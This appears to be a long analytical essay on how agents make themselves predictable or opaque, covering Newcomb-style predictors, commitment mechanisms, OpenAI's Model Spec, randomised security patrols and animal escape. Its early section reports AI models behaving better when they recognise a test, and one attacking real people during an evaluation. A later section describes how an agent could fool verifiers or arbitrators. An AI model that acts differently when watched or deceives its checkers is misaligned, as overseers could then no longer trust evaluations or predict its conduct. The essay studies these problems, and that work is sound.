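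The argument fails if the programs can distinguish a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues think a trusted third party could prevent this in simple cases. Suppose Alice and Bob will each give generously to a charity if the other does. They authorise Cecile, whom they both trust, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them, and each gives her a program that receives a list of earlier results and returns an amount. A program that receives only numbers can't distinguish a run that will move money from one that won't. But if the programs had to log in to their owners' bank accounts and make the payments themselves, Cecile would need to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

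### Tests the agent can recognise

Developers who test an AI system before releasing it are also simulating its future behaviour. Their tests predict that behaviour only if the system can't tell a test from real use, or behaves the same way in both. cheema (2026) calls the second property evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

In Alice's first game, simulation can fail to deter theft even if the AI recognises only a small share of simulations. Suppose Bobble's AI recognises one simulation in ten and never mistakes the real case for a simulation. Bobble can tell it to behave when it recognises a simulation and to steal otherwise. To deter this, Alice has to simulate about 93% of the time instead of 83%, and her average payoff falls from 16.25 to about 15.3. If the AI recognises more than one simulation in six, she can't deter theft at all.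 Even if she simulated every time, the AI would pass more than a sixth of her tests and take 150 after each pass, so Bobble would average more than the 25 it gets with an honest AI.

By late 2026, leading models often suspected that they were being tested. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

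Anthropic's November report on the model contains a more demanding measure. Investigators reviewed transcripts of automated audits using tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored how much awareness of being tested had influenced the model's behaviour. The judge linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that the report gives little or no information about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so a reader can't tell how much to discount the audit results.

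A test can still be useful when a model suspects it is being tested. If the model suspects a test just as strongly during real work, it can't save its good behaviour for tests. In the recursive simulations, each program cooperates because it is 99% sure that it is a copy. A forecast fails when the model suspects a test more strongly during actual tests than during real work, and behaves differently as a result.

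peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure whether a model acts on such information. The experiment put two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in an environment built to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
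|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Predicting Fable 5.2's conduct from the runs with the extra line would have underestimated its cheating in the runs without it by a factor of nearly five. The older model cheated more, but its labelled tests predicted its behaviour in the other runs much better. The experiment took only a couple of days and compared the two conditions in a single environment, which peralice chose because an earlier study suggested it would be especially telling. The size of the effect may therefore not be typical.

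A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, during one of the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran the model in simulated replicas of the evaluation. In these replicas, the model often concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were simulated.

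A mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat misconduct in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a simulation. In July, the model had reasoned in the same way before it attacked real people.

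## How a stronger agent can stay predictable to a weaker one

The testers in these experiments could run the model whose behavior they wanted to predict. In other cases, a predictor may have far too little computing power to run the agent, while the agent has enough to run the predictor. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, this advantage costs the agent a million dollars.

### A predictor that the agent can compute

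The variant is called "agent simulates predictor". Gary Drescher, who writes on philosophy and artificial intelligence, proposed it in April 2010, distilling it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that the computer scientist Wei Dai and others had discussed. Vladimir Slepnev published a formal version in 2011. The predictor relies on a rough understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing it can do, rather than running a copy of the agent. But the agent can calculate exactly what she will do.

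Drescher's agent follows updateless decision theory. For each choice open to it, it asks what would follow if its program produced that choice, and it takes the choice with the best result. If an ordinary Newcomb predictor runs a copy of this agent, the agent takes one box, because the copy will do the same and the predictor will fill the box. Against the weaker predictor, the reasoning goes as follows:

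1. The agent computes the predictor's program and learns whether she fills the opaque box.
2. The answer is now a settled fact for the agent. It has the same answer in hand whether it imagines taking one box or two.
3. With the contents settled, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can't follow the agent's calculations, but she knows which theory it uses and that it is able to compute her program. That is enough for her to work through steps 1 to 3 herself, so she leaves the opaque box empty.
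5. The agent's calculation correctly tells it that the box is empty. It takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

Both parties predict each other correctly. An agent that used the same theory but was too weak to carry out step 1 could have received the million. Vinge's principle doesn't help the stronger agent here. The predictor could never foresee its moves in a hard game of chess, but it can foresee this choice from one fact about how the agent reasons.

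### Two formal cases

The blog post *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which credits its main idea to the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, separates two kinds of strength by giving one party stronger axioms and the other more computing power. The first party reasons from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true, while the second reasons from Peano arithmetic. The post gives the parties imaginary machines that instantly report whether a proof exists, but the argument also works for ordinary programs that search for proofs up to some length.

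The agent goes through the possible winnings from highest to lowest: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing. For each sum, it searches for a proof that one of its actions would win it, and it takes the action from the first proof it finds. The predictor fills the opaque box only if she can prove that the agent will take that box alone.

In the first case, the agent has stronger axioms and the predictor has more computing power. The agent can't compute what the predictor will do, but it can prove that her prediction will be right, because her axioms prove only truths and she has enough computing power to follow the agent's program to its end. The agent can't find a proof that some action brings $1,001,000, since it would act on that proof, and the predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty, making the conclusion false. It can prove that taking one box brings the next highest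 sum, $1,000,000, so it takes one box, and the box is full.

The second case swaps their strengths, so the agent can compute the predictor's decision directly. If the predictor has filled the box, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000. If she hasn't, the best it can prove is that taking both brings $1,000. The agent takes both in either case, and the predictor's stronger axioms let her prove that it will without knowing how her own search will end, so she leaves the box empty.

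| | Predictor | Agent | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent trusts predictor** | Weaker axioms, more computing | Stronger axioms, less computing | One box | $1,000,000 |
| **Agent simulates predictor** | Stronger axioms, less computing | Weaker axioms, more computing | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The successful agent has a reason to trust the prediction without knowing what it is, while the unsuccessful agent knows the prediction but can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The unsuccessful agent ends up $999,000 poorer, though one could defend it because it has no proof that the predictor's predictions are tied to what it does. It can prove that taking one box would bring it nothing, yet an agent that reliably took one box would have found a million dollars inside.

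### Acting contrary to a prediction

An agent that can work out what a predictor expects can choose to do the opposite, much as Scriven's contrary person did. Computer scientists call this diagonalization, after an argument by the mathematician Georg Cantor.

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that others can predict an agent even if it could defy a prediction it has heard. To predict Bob, Alice needs only slightly more computing power than he has, and she must keep the prediction from him until he has acted. She could seal it in an envelope, or encrypt it and release the key afterwards. Neither precaution works if Bob has more computing power than Alice and knows her program, because he can compute the prediction himself.

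Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* describes the contest between predictors and evaders as an arms race in computing resources. For any given limit on computing time, some predictor can learn to predict every evader that stays within the limit, and some evader can learn to evade every predictor that stays within it. A superhuman agent would presumably win this race against people if it entered.

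In Newcomb's problem, a stronger agent has no reason to try to outthink the predictor. Suppose the agent computes whether the opaque box is full, then takes both boxes if it is full and only the opaque one if it is empty. A predictor who reasons correctly can never prove that this agent will take one box, because she would then fill the opaque box and the agent would take both. She leaves it empty, so the agent gets nothing. An agent that always takes both boxes gets $1,000, and one that lets the predictor see it will take only the opaque box does far better still.

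### Deciding before computing the prediction

The agent loses the million because its choice depends on a calculation that the predictor can't repeat. It could avoid the loss by deciding how it will choose before it does the calculation. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, develops this idea for agents that use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. A logical inductor eventually learns to rely on the results of stronger axioms, so the difference between the agent and the predictor is one of computing time.

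Demski's agent first runs the inductor for a short time. It uses the resulting rough beliefs to pick a policy, which is a program that turns whatever it learns later into an action. Then it runs the inductor for much longer and follows the policy. The predictor has less total time than the agent, but enough to repeat the short first stage and find out which policy the agent picked. When the agent picks its policy, it doesn't yet know what she will predict, and it can still see that policies of taking one box are correlated with full boxes.

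The agent's best policy depends on how the predictor responds. If she puts money in the box in proportion to her confidence that the agent will take only one box, it should always do so. If she fills the box whenever she is at least 95% confident, the agent should take one box slightly more than 95% of the time. That earns it about $1,000,050 on average, $50 more than always taking one box.

Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick", mainly because nothing in it determines how long the first stage should last. An agent that picks its policy too early may be stuck with one based on foolish beliefs, while an agent that waits too long will already have computed the prediction. Every agent that commits itself in ignorance faces some version of this trade-off, and there may be no general way out of it. An agent could try to learn everything and then ignore whatever it would have been better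 off not knowing, but what it has learned could affect its decision about what to ignore.

*Notes on "Can you control the past"* explains the remedy less technically. A person can let a choice depend on everything he is thinking and feeling, including the wind on his face, or he can reduce the situation to a simple, abstract problem and base his choice on that. The notes imagine Omicron, a weaker version of the usual Newcomb predictor, who can't work out what a person will draw but can easily work out whether he will take one box. He can keep all his other thoughts, as long as they don't affect this decision. A stronger agent could likewise compute the output of the predictor's program, as long as it didn't let the result change its choice.

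### Whether an agent could learn this from experience

Many AI systems learn their habits by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied agents that estimate the value of each action from its past rewards and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent takes one box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. Taking one box gives an average reward of 10*p*, and taking both gives 10*p* + 5.

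Taking both therefore always looks better by 5. Yet the agent's average is 5 + 5*p*, which is 10 if it always takes one box and 5 if it always takes both. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind, if it keeps trying both options, can settle only on a policy whose actions are best when others expect the agent to follow it. Here the only such policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stopped trying both options early could keep taking one box.

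The result depends on what the predictor foresees. If she predicts each act with fixed accuracy, including the learner's experiments, one-boxing is followed by more money, and an ordinary learner can discover this. Other kinds of learner do well even when she responds only to the policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested an agent designed to plan for the worst case. It took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below, which was the best policy in each case.

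Neither experiment involved an agent that could compute its predictor's prediction. If such an agent met many predictors, it might notice that the box was full whenever it had decided quickly and empty whenever it had done long calculations first, and learn to skip the calculations. This works only if it has many encounters and cares enough about the later ones. An agent facing its first or last predictor would have to learn in some other way, perhaps by using some of its thinking time on small practice problems until it saw that deciding early gave better results. It might also learn this only after computing the prediction, in which case taking both boxes is probably the best it can do.

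### Whether the problem is fair

No decision theory can do well in every imaginable problem, since somebody could always offer a prize for using a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected the complaint that Newcomb's problem is unfair in this way, because the predictor responds only to what the agent decides, however it reaches the decision. Leong (2018), in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem*, doubts that this defence covers a predictor who can follow only simple reasoning. Two agents that would both take one box may get different results from such a predictor because one of them reasons in a more complicated way.

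People who replied to Leong disagreed. One had defined three classes of fair problems and found that this problem fitted none of them. Another imagined a long series of such encounters, in which the predictor learns from experience what the agent does. The predictor would eventually predict any agent with a steady policy, whatever its code, so only the policy would matter. A third thought a problem was fair if it captured something about real situations. When that person objected that greater predictive power shouldn't harm an agent, Leong answered that this is "just life when interacting with other agents".

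The label matters for grading decision theories, but much less to an agent that wants the money. A bank may refuse a loan to a sound business because the business's accounts are too complicated to follow. Whether or not this is fair, the owner can fix the problem by keeping simpler accounts.

### Rules and proofs that a weaker party can check

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (Leskelä, 2020) surveys ways advanced AI systems could make credible commitments. Leskelä uses "ability to commit" to mean an agent's ability to give others the same picture of its future conduct that it has itself. The survey is mainly about AI systems dealing with each other, but most of the problems it describes get worse if the other party is a person.

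Modern AI systems come out of large-scale training and may be as messy inside as brains, whereas early writers on AI safety often assumed compact, elegant designs that others could read. Leskelä suggests that people could be more credible than such systems, because humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them for cooperation and separately trained systems don't. But an agent that wanted more trading partners would have a reason to rebuild itself in a more readable form. Superhuman systems might therefore start out poor at making commitments and become good at it in later generations.

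An agent can make itself predictable on one point, without changing the rest of how it thinks, by adopting a short rule and no longer judging that kind of case on its merits. The weaker party then has to check that the rule settles the case she cares about and that the agent will keep to it. For example, a company's AI system with a rule against transferring more than $10,000 without a manager's approval could follow the rule to the letter and still empty the account through a hundred smaller transfers. A good record is also limited evidence that an agent will keep to its rule, as Bellot and colleagues' medical AI showed.

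The agent could also prove that it will follow the rule. The agent does the hard work of finding the proof, and the weaker party only has to run a proof checker, as with Duclaux and colleagues' proofs. In the second formal case above, an agent whose choice followed from one line of code could send the predictor a proof that it would take one box.

She would still have to establish for herself that the formal statement means what she thinks it means, and that the program in the proof is the one that will actually choose. Leskelä describes how an agent could exploit the second point by secretly changing its surroundings before it makes itself readable. For instance, it might start another program on a different computer to undo whatever the first one does. The proof about the first program would still be valid, but she couldn't use it to predict what would happen to her.

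Dividing an agent into separate modules raises a similar difficulty. Each module would be smaller and easier to understand than the whole agent, but Leskelä doubts this is enough, because an agent might use a trustworthy module for an untrustworthy purpose. For example, the agent could use a module that drafts honest contracts to draft one with a company it knows is about to go bankrupt.

### Mechanisms, delegates and arbitrators

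With a simple mechanism, the weaker party doesn't need to understand the agent. Leskelä's examples include companies that invest in equipment useful for only one strategy, and armies that mobilise troops they could not easily recall. Similarly, if a seller wants to be sure of payment, the agent can put the money in an escrow account that releases it on delivery. The seller must still check the escrow's terms and whether the agent controls the company that certifies deliveries. The mechanism's simplicity protects her less the more the agent knows about its surroundings that she doesn't.

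Simple mechanisms can also fail even when the agents are honest. Unforeseen conditions such as unusual weather have triggered false alarms in systems meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation, and nearly caused launches. Leskelä thinks most interesting agreements are too complicated to put into such a mechanism.

The agent could instead appoint a delegate with different goals. Economists have studied owners who hire a manager to keep a company in its market regardless of profit, which makes rivals less likely to try to drive it out. This works if rivals can see what the manager wants, and a delegate as complicated as the agent that appointed it is no easier to understand. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watches. Somebody still has to carry out the deal afterwards, though, and that probably takes a more general agent.

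If the two sides can't check each other, a third party could do it for them. Leskelä imagines an arbitrator with far more computing power than either side, which would only verify their intentions and leave punishment to others. Several agents of similar ability could build it together, so that none could secretly bias it. Its advantage over them might have to be enormous, since researchers have studied a worm with 302 neurons for years and still can't fully explain its behaviour. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as the agents grew, and the gains from their agreements might not justify the resources required.

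A person can't check the verdicts of such an arbitrator, so she has to check who designed it, who can alter it, and whether any of them answers to the agent. If a much stronger agent helps build the arbitrator, it could hide a flaw that the other builders would miss. The agent might also improve until it could deceive the arbitrator.

Using trust that already exists takes less effort. If agent A trusts agent B because they share many components, and B trusts agent C because they have worked together, B can vouch for A and C to each other. This fails if B is mistaken or has something to gain from lying.

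Whether any of this can work against a determined deceiver depends on how hard it is to hide intentions compared with detecting them, which Leskelä leaves open. A commenter on the survey is more hopeful, arguing that one advanced system may find it easier to examine another's neural network than to disguise its own. That would help a person only if she had an advanced system she could trust. Without one, she is probably best off with a simple mechanism, provided the deal is simple enough for it and she can inspect the mechanism's surroundings.

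### Rules and judgment in OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers already publish rules to tell people what their systems will do. OpenAI's main document of this kind is the Model Spec, which the company calls a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI argues there that the public needs a clear framework as AI systems become more capable. The aims of the October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), included preventing serious harm and protecting the company from legal and reputational damage.

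OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and gave models' judgment a larger role. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), as well as interpreting instructions, models should now understand people's intentions and values well enough to act sensibly when the instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision removes much of the detailed style guidance but keeps firm safety boundaries and an updated chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

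An outsider can predict a model's behavior most easily where it has firm boundaries. If she knows that the model will never help with some task, she doesn't need to know how it thinks, and a single violation shows that the boundary failed. To predict the model's judgment calls, she has to work out what someone who understood the user's aims would do.

A new part of the Spec tells models to consider earlier conversations, memories and other context when working out what a user wants. Two people who type the same request may therefore get different responses. This is harder for an outsider to predict than a fixed rule, but it may be easier for the user, because she knows what she meant and doesn't have to know the rules.

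Worked examples could help outsiders predict judgments if they covered cases where values conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new Spec's examples don't. In those examples, several considerations support the same answer, so neither a model nor a reader learns what to do in a hard case. Mowshowitz also finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, which suggests that the move from rules to judgment is smaller than the reorganisation makes it look.

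OpenAI, not its models, chose this mixture of rules and judgment. The agent in Drescher's problem makes itself predictable to get the million, and it has a reason to stay predictable as long as predictors pay for it. A designer may want a predictable model to satisfy customers or regulators, whether or not the model benefits.

Demski describes a creator who examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. An agent that chose its policy early enough would therefore plant, but one that chose only after noticing it was already running could stop planting, reasoning that the creator had already decided to run it.

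A designer who can't count on the first kind of reasoning has to train the conduct in directly, and everyone else then needs to know whether the training worked. They can't learn that from the Spec, which describes the behaviour OpenAI wants. The Spec also doesn't commit OpenAI to keep wanting it. When OpenAI retired the old style rules, anyone who had used those rules to predict the models had to start again.

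## When randomness or secrecy serves an agent better

An agent has good reason to hide its next move from an opponent who could exploit it, though it may have no reason to hide the probability of each move. For example, a striker who announced where he would aim his next penalty would only help the goalkeeper. By contrast, OpenAI publishes rules for its models partly because people get more use out of a model they can predict.

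### Matching pennies

Anna and Ben each put a penny on the table under one hand, heads or tails up. Anna wins Ben's penny if the two match, and he wins hers if they differ. If Ben can foresee Anna's choice, he plays the opposite and she loses every round. If she tosses her penny instead, she wins half the rounds on average whatever he does, so she breaks even.

It doesn't matter if Ben knows that she is tossing a coin, because heads and tails do equally well against a fair toss. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved a general version of this, the minimax theorem, for every game with two players and a finite number of actions in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each such game has a value. One player can choose odds that guarantee her at least that value on average, and the other can choose odds that stop her from averaging more. Her guarantee holds against every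 action he could take, so it holds even if he knows her odds, as long as he doesn't learn which action she has drawn before he chooses his own.

Tossing the coin protects Anna, but it also prevents her from profiting from Ben's habits. If he plays heads 60% of the time, she could win an average of a fifth of a penny per round by always playing heads, until he noticed. A player who is much better at predicting than her opponent may prefer to outguess him. She may also be able to stay unpredictable without a coin. A comment on *more on predicting agents* suggests that an agent with no source of true randomness could use its computing power to produce pseudorandom numbers, which come from a formula but look random and are hard for others to compute. This works only while the opponent has less computing power or doesn't know the formula.

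### Guarding two buildings

When an agent randomizes, the best odds are often uneven. Suppose a security chief has one guard and two buildings. She loses 4 if a thief robs the first building and 1 if he robs the second, but he can't rob a guarded building. The thief knows her policy and chooses the building where her expected loss is greater.

If the guard always stands at the first building, the thief robs the second and she loses 1. Suppose instead that she draws lots each morning and guards the first building with probability *p*. She then loses 4(1 − *p*) on average if the thief attacks the first building, and *p* on average if the thief attacks the second. When *p* is 0.8, her average loss is 0.8 wherever the thief goes.

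| Policy | Thief's best target | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard the second building | First | 4 |
| Guard each building half the time | First | 2 |
| Always guard the first building | Second | 1 |
| Guard the first building 80% of the time, draw kept secret | Either | 0.8 |
| Guard the first building 80% of the time, draw known to the thief | Whichever is unguarded | 1.6 |

An even split between the buildings loses twice as much as always guarding the first, so randomising with the wrong odds can be worse than being completely predictable. An 80/20 split is also worse if the thief always learns the draw, because it then loses 1.6 a day instead of 1. If the thief learns the draw on more than a quarter of days, the chief does better to keep the guard at the first building. A fixed rota of four days at the first building and one at the second keeps the 80/20 proportions but is predictable,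 so a thief who knows it can also take 1.6 a day.

### The patrol scheduler at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport had a rota of this kind. They set up one vehicle checkpoint a day on the roads into the airport and moved it through a fixed, repeating sequence. In August 2007 they began using a program called ARMOR, which *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes. From that November, the program also assigned dog teams to terminals.

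ARMOR models the police as a leader who commits to odds and the attacker as a follower who has watched long enough to learn them. It allows for several types of attacker, such as a well-financed group and an amateur, and for attacks doing more damage in some places than others. An attacker may value the publicity even if the police catch him, so the game isn't one of pure conflict, and the police can gain from committing to odds as Conitzer's leader did. The program works out the best odds and draws a schedule from them. In an example with three roads and two checkpoints, where roads A and B matter much more than C, it might put the checkpoints on A and B 70% of the time and use each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. Officers can overrule a schedule, but the program warns them if a change goes strongly against the odds.

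In the researchers' model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams that went to each terminal with equal probability. On one Friday, the three teams scored 1.37 and the six scored −1.47. But choosing terminals with equal probability is a weak baseline, as the example of the two buildings shows, and the model assumes that attackers behave as the theory predicts.

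*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reviews the other evidence. In laboratory experiments, people played a game in which they tried to steal treasure from pirates, who stood in for the airport police. ARMOR's schedules did better than schedules drawn with equal odds in every version, whether the players could see the pirates' strategy perfectly or not at all. The players weren't terrorists, but the experiments did test the schedules against people, who often depart from what game theory predicts.

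The evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, including more than 20 guns in one car. Nobody knows how many the old rota would have found, and Pita and colleagues had already said that earlier arrests did not come from a controlled experiment. Nor can anyone count the attacks that the schedule deterred. Switching the system off on some days for comparison would be unethical. The airport also started using several checkpoints a day and moving them during the day, so any improvement in security might be due as much to those changes as to the randomized schedule.

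The police were open about ARMOR, and local television, the *Los Angeles Times* and *Newsweek* all covered it. Taylor and colleagues point out that this publicity does no harm, because ARMOR is designed on the assumption that attackers know the policy, and experts thought the publicity might help deter them.

### Tossing a coin against a predictor

In an old puzzle, a man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow. Death, a hostile and very accurate predictor, has predicted which city he will choose and is waiting for him there. If he decides by reasoning, Death will have foreseen the result. The puzzle has the same structure as the game of matching pennies, but with the man's life at stake. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) analyzes the case where he can toss a fair coin that even Death can't predict. Tossing it gives him an even chance of living, and evidential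 decision theory recommends doing so.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem puts a million dollars in the opaque box for people she expects to leave the other box alone, so she isn't hostile. Whether tossing a coin helps depends on how she treats people who do it, which the usual statement of the problem leaves out.

In an endnote to his 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem, Nozick stipulates that if the predictor foresees that the agent will consciously randomise, she leaves the opaque box empty. Neal calls this restriction unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty if the agent uses logarithms while thinking the problem over. The restriction does look arbitrary as part of a puzzle about rational choice, but a predictor who cared about her record might well adopt it, because she can't reliably predict what randomisers will choose.

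Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005), proposes a gentler rule. If the agent will take one box with probability *p*, the predictor fills the opaque box with that same probability. His average payoff is then

1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* is 1. Each percentage point of doubt costs him $9,990, so he does best to be completely predictable.

The blog post *Cheating Omega* describes a predictor whom an agent can exploit by randomising. She fills the box whenever he is more likely than not to take only that one. He tosses two coins that she can't foresee and takes both boxes only if both coins land tails. He will probably take one box, so she fills it, and he averages $1,000,250. With odds closer to even, he can average almost $500 more than he would by always taking one box. The advantage remains if she makes random mistakes, as long as she makes them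 equally often whatever he does.

Neal considers a predictor who can't directly observe the agent's odds of making each choice. She runs three simulations of the agent, each of which randomises separately, and predicts the choice that the majority make. The agent's best plan is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. A single two-boxing simulation doesn't change the majority, and two are very unlikely, so the agent occasionally collects an extra $1,000 at little risk to the million. On average, this earns the agent eight cents more than always taking one box.

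The table gives the agent's average payoff in dollars against each of these predictors, depending on how likely he is to take one box.

| When the predictor fills the opaque box | 100% | 75% | 51% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never for randomisers (Nozick) | 1,000,000 | 250 | 490 | 1,000 |
| With the same probability (Aaronson) | 1,000,000 | 750,250 | 510,490 | 1,000 |
| If two of three simulations take one box (Neal) | 1,000,000 | 844,000 | 515,488 | 1,000 |
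| If one box is more likely than not (*Cheating Omega*) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,250 | 1,000,490 | 1,000 |

An agent who doesn't know which predictor he faces should probably not flip coins to decide. The two-coin plan gains him $250 against the last predictor but loses him $249,750 against Aaronson's, so it is worth trying only if he is more than 99.9% sure that he isn't facing Aaronson's.

The plan also takes more self-control than it seems to. Neal notes that an agent who has settled on his odds may be able to deduce what the predictor did. Once he has decided to take one box 75% of the time, he knows that the box is full, and he could ignore the coins and take both. If the predictor foresees that he will, she leaves the box empty. So he has to follow the coin tosses even when that means leaving $1,000 behind, just as he would if he had simply resolved to take one box.

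The predictor could also change her rule. Against agents who take one box 51% of the time, she is right only 51% of the time, and later agents who look at her record may stop trusting her predictions. One commenter on *Cheating Omega* suggests that she fill the box only for people who are more than 99.95% likely to take one box, so that agents could gain at most 50 cents by randomising. Another suggests removing money in proportion to the chance that the agent takes both boxes, as Aaronson's predictor does on average. The post's author objects that this alters the deal. It does, but most real predictors are free to alter it. If a bank finds that its borrowers repay just often enough to qualify for a loan, it will raise the standard.

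### Erratic escape in animals

Many animals flee in a different direction each time something attacks them, and biologists have long supposed that this makes them harder to catch. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022) tested this idea with predatory fish called blue acaras in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*. The prey was a small target that a robot under the tank moved with magnets. When a fish came within 27 centimetres, the target fled in a straight line, always at the same angle to the fish's approach for some fish and at an angle that changed at random over 20 trials for others.

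Prey that fled at random angles lasted no longer than prey that fled at predictable ones. Fish that could predict the angle adjusted their speed before the chase began, approaching faster if they expected the prey to flee directly away from them. Fish that couldn't predict it approached at a medium speed. When the prey fled at a sharp angle, they made up for it by accelerating harder, which may have used some extra energy.

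Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference*, found more support for unpredictability, though their evidence was less direct. They compared desert rodents that live in the same places: jerboas, which hop and run on two legs, and jirds, which run on four. They filmed the animals fleeing from a simulated predator and measured how hard it was to predict each position from the one before. This differs from measuring how much an animal swerves, because wide, regular curves are no harder to predict than narrow, regular ones.

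One of the two jerboa species was clearly less predictable than the jirds, and the difference for the other was just short of statistical significance. Both jerboa species spent more time in the open than the jirds did, which would be risky for an animal that is easy to catch. But Moore and colleagues didn't measure how often predators caught the animals, and jerboas differ from jirds in other ways that might make them bolder.

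The two studies are easier to reconcile if we consider when the predator has to commit. Owls and snakes hunt jerboas by striking where the animal is about to be, so they may miss if they guess wrong. A blue acara can see which way the prey has gone and turn after it. The robotic prey also made only one random choice, after which the fish had nothing left to guess. *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt* describes an experiment in which people chased targets on a screen and caught the predictable ones more often than the erratic ones. Another study, in which people tracked prey in virtual reality, found that erratic movement helped the prey only when combined with regular movement into a more complex path. *Dietary Escitalopram Reduces Movement Variability and Enhances Behavioral Predictability in Drosophila melanogaster* cites earlier work by the same team, in which spiders were less likely to catch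 flies whose turning varied more.

The goalkeeper is in the owl's position because he has to dive before he can see where the ball is going. If he could wait, the striker would gain little by randomising.

### When an agent meets both partners and opponents

A jerboa has little reason to let anyone predict its path, but most agents also deal with parties who would do something useful for them if they knew what to expect. Suppose a merchant crosses the hills every day by the north road or the south road. If people knew which road she would take, customers would come out to meet her on some days and robbers would attack her on others. She can't tell in advance which kind of day it is, and the robbers can find out anything the customers can.

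Compare her takings with what she would make by tossing a coin for the road each morning. Let *g* be what she gains on a customer day if people can foresee her road, and *c* what she loses on a robber day for the same reason. If customer days make up a share *s* of the total, always taking the north road changes her average by

*sg* − (1 − *s*)*c*.

She should be predictable if *sg* > (1 − *s*)*c*, or equivalently if *s* > *c*/(*g* + *c*). If she gains 60 on a customer day and loses 90 on a robber day, more than 60% of days must be customer days. If the gain and loss are equal, more than half must be. Tossing a coin is her best defence against the robbers, so above this threshold she does better by being predictable than by using the best defence available.

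She may not have to choose between the two extremes. Suppose customers will come out if they are at least 90% sure of her road. If she takes the north road nine days in ten, she meets them nine times in ten and gains an average of 54 per customer day. Robbers who wait on the north road meet her 90% of the time instead of 50%, which lowers her loss on a robber day from 90 to 72.

| Share of customer days | Merchant's best policy |
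|---|---|
| Below 57% | Toss a coin |
| 57% to 75% | Take the north road 90% of the time |
| Above 75% | Always take the north road |

This is possible because her customers will tolerate some doubt. Alice wouldn't have tolerated it after paying to simulate Bob's robot, because the hidden randomness made the simulation useless to her.

Openness can benefit even rivals. Liu, Ni and colleagues, in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2025), study a contest in which two sides divide fixed budgets among several battlefields. Each side gets a share of every battlefield in proportion to what it spent there. If one side's budget is large enough compared with the other's, both sometimes do better when that side openly commits to a plan than when they choose at the same time. This is possible because the two sides may value the battlefields differently, so one can gain without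 the other losing. Many rivalries between companies are probably more like this than like matching pennies.

### Telling some people and not others

The merchant's difficulty would disappear if she could tell her customers which road she was taking without telling the robbers. She would then gain *g* on every customer day and lose nothing on the others. Agents are often predictable to one party and opaque to another. A company, for example, shows its accounts to its bank but not to its competitors. This works only as long as the people who are told keep the secret, and a customer might sell the news to the robbers.

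An agent can also choose which facts to disclose, but other people may draw conclusions from what it leaves out. Suppose five people are selling used cars worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000. Each owner knows his car's value and can prove it for free by showing an inspection report, which he can't forge. For a car without a report, buyers offer the average value of all the cars without reports.

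1. If nobody shows a report, buyers offer $3,000 for any car. The owners of the two best cars can get more by showing theirs, so they do.
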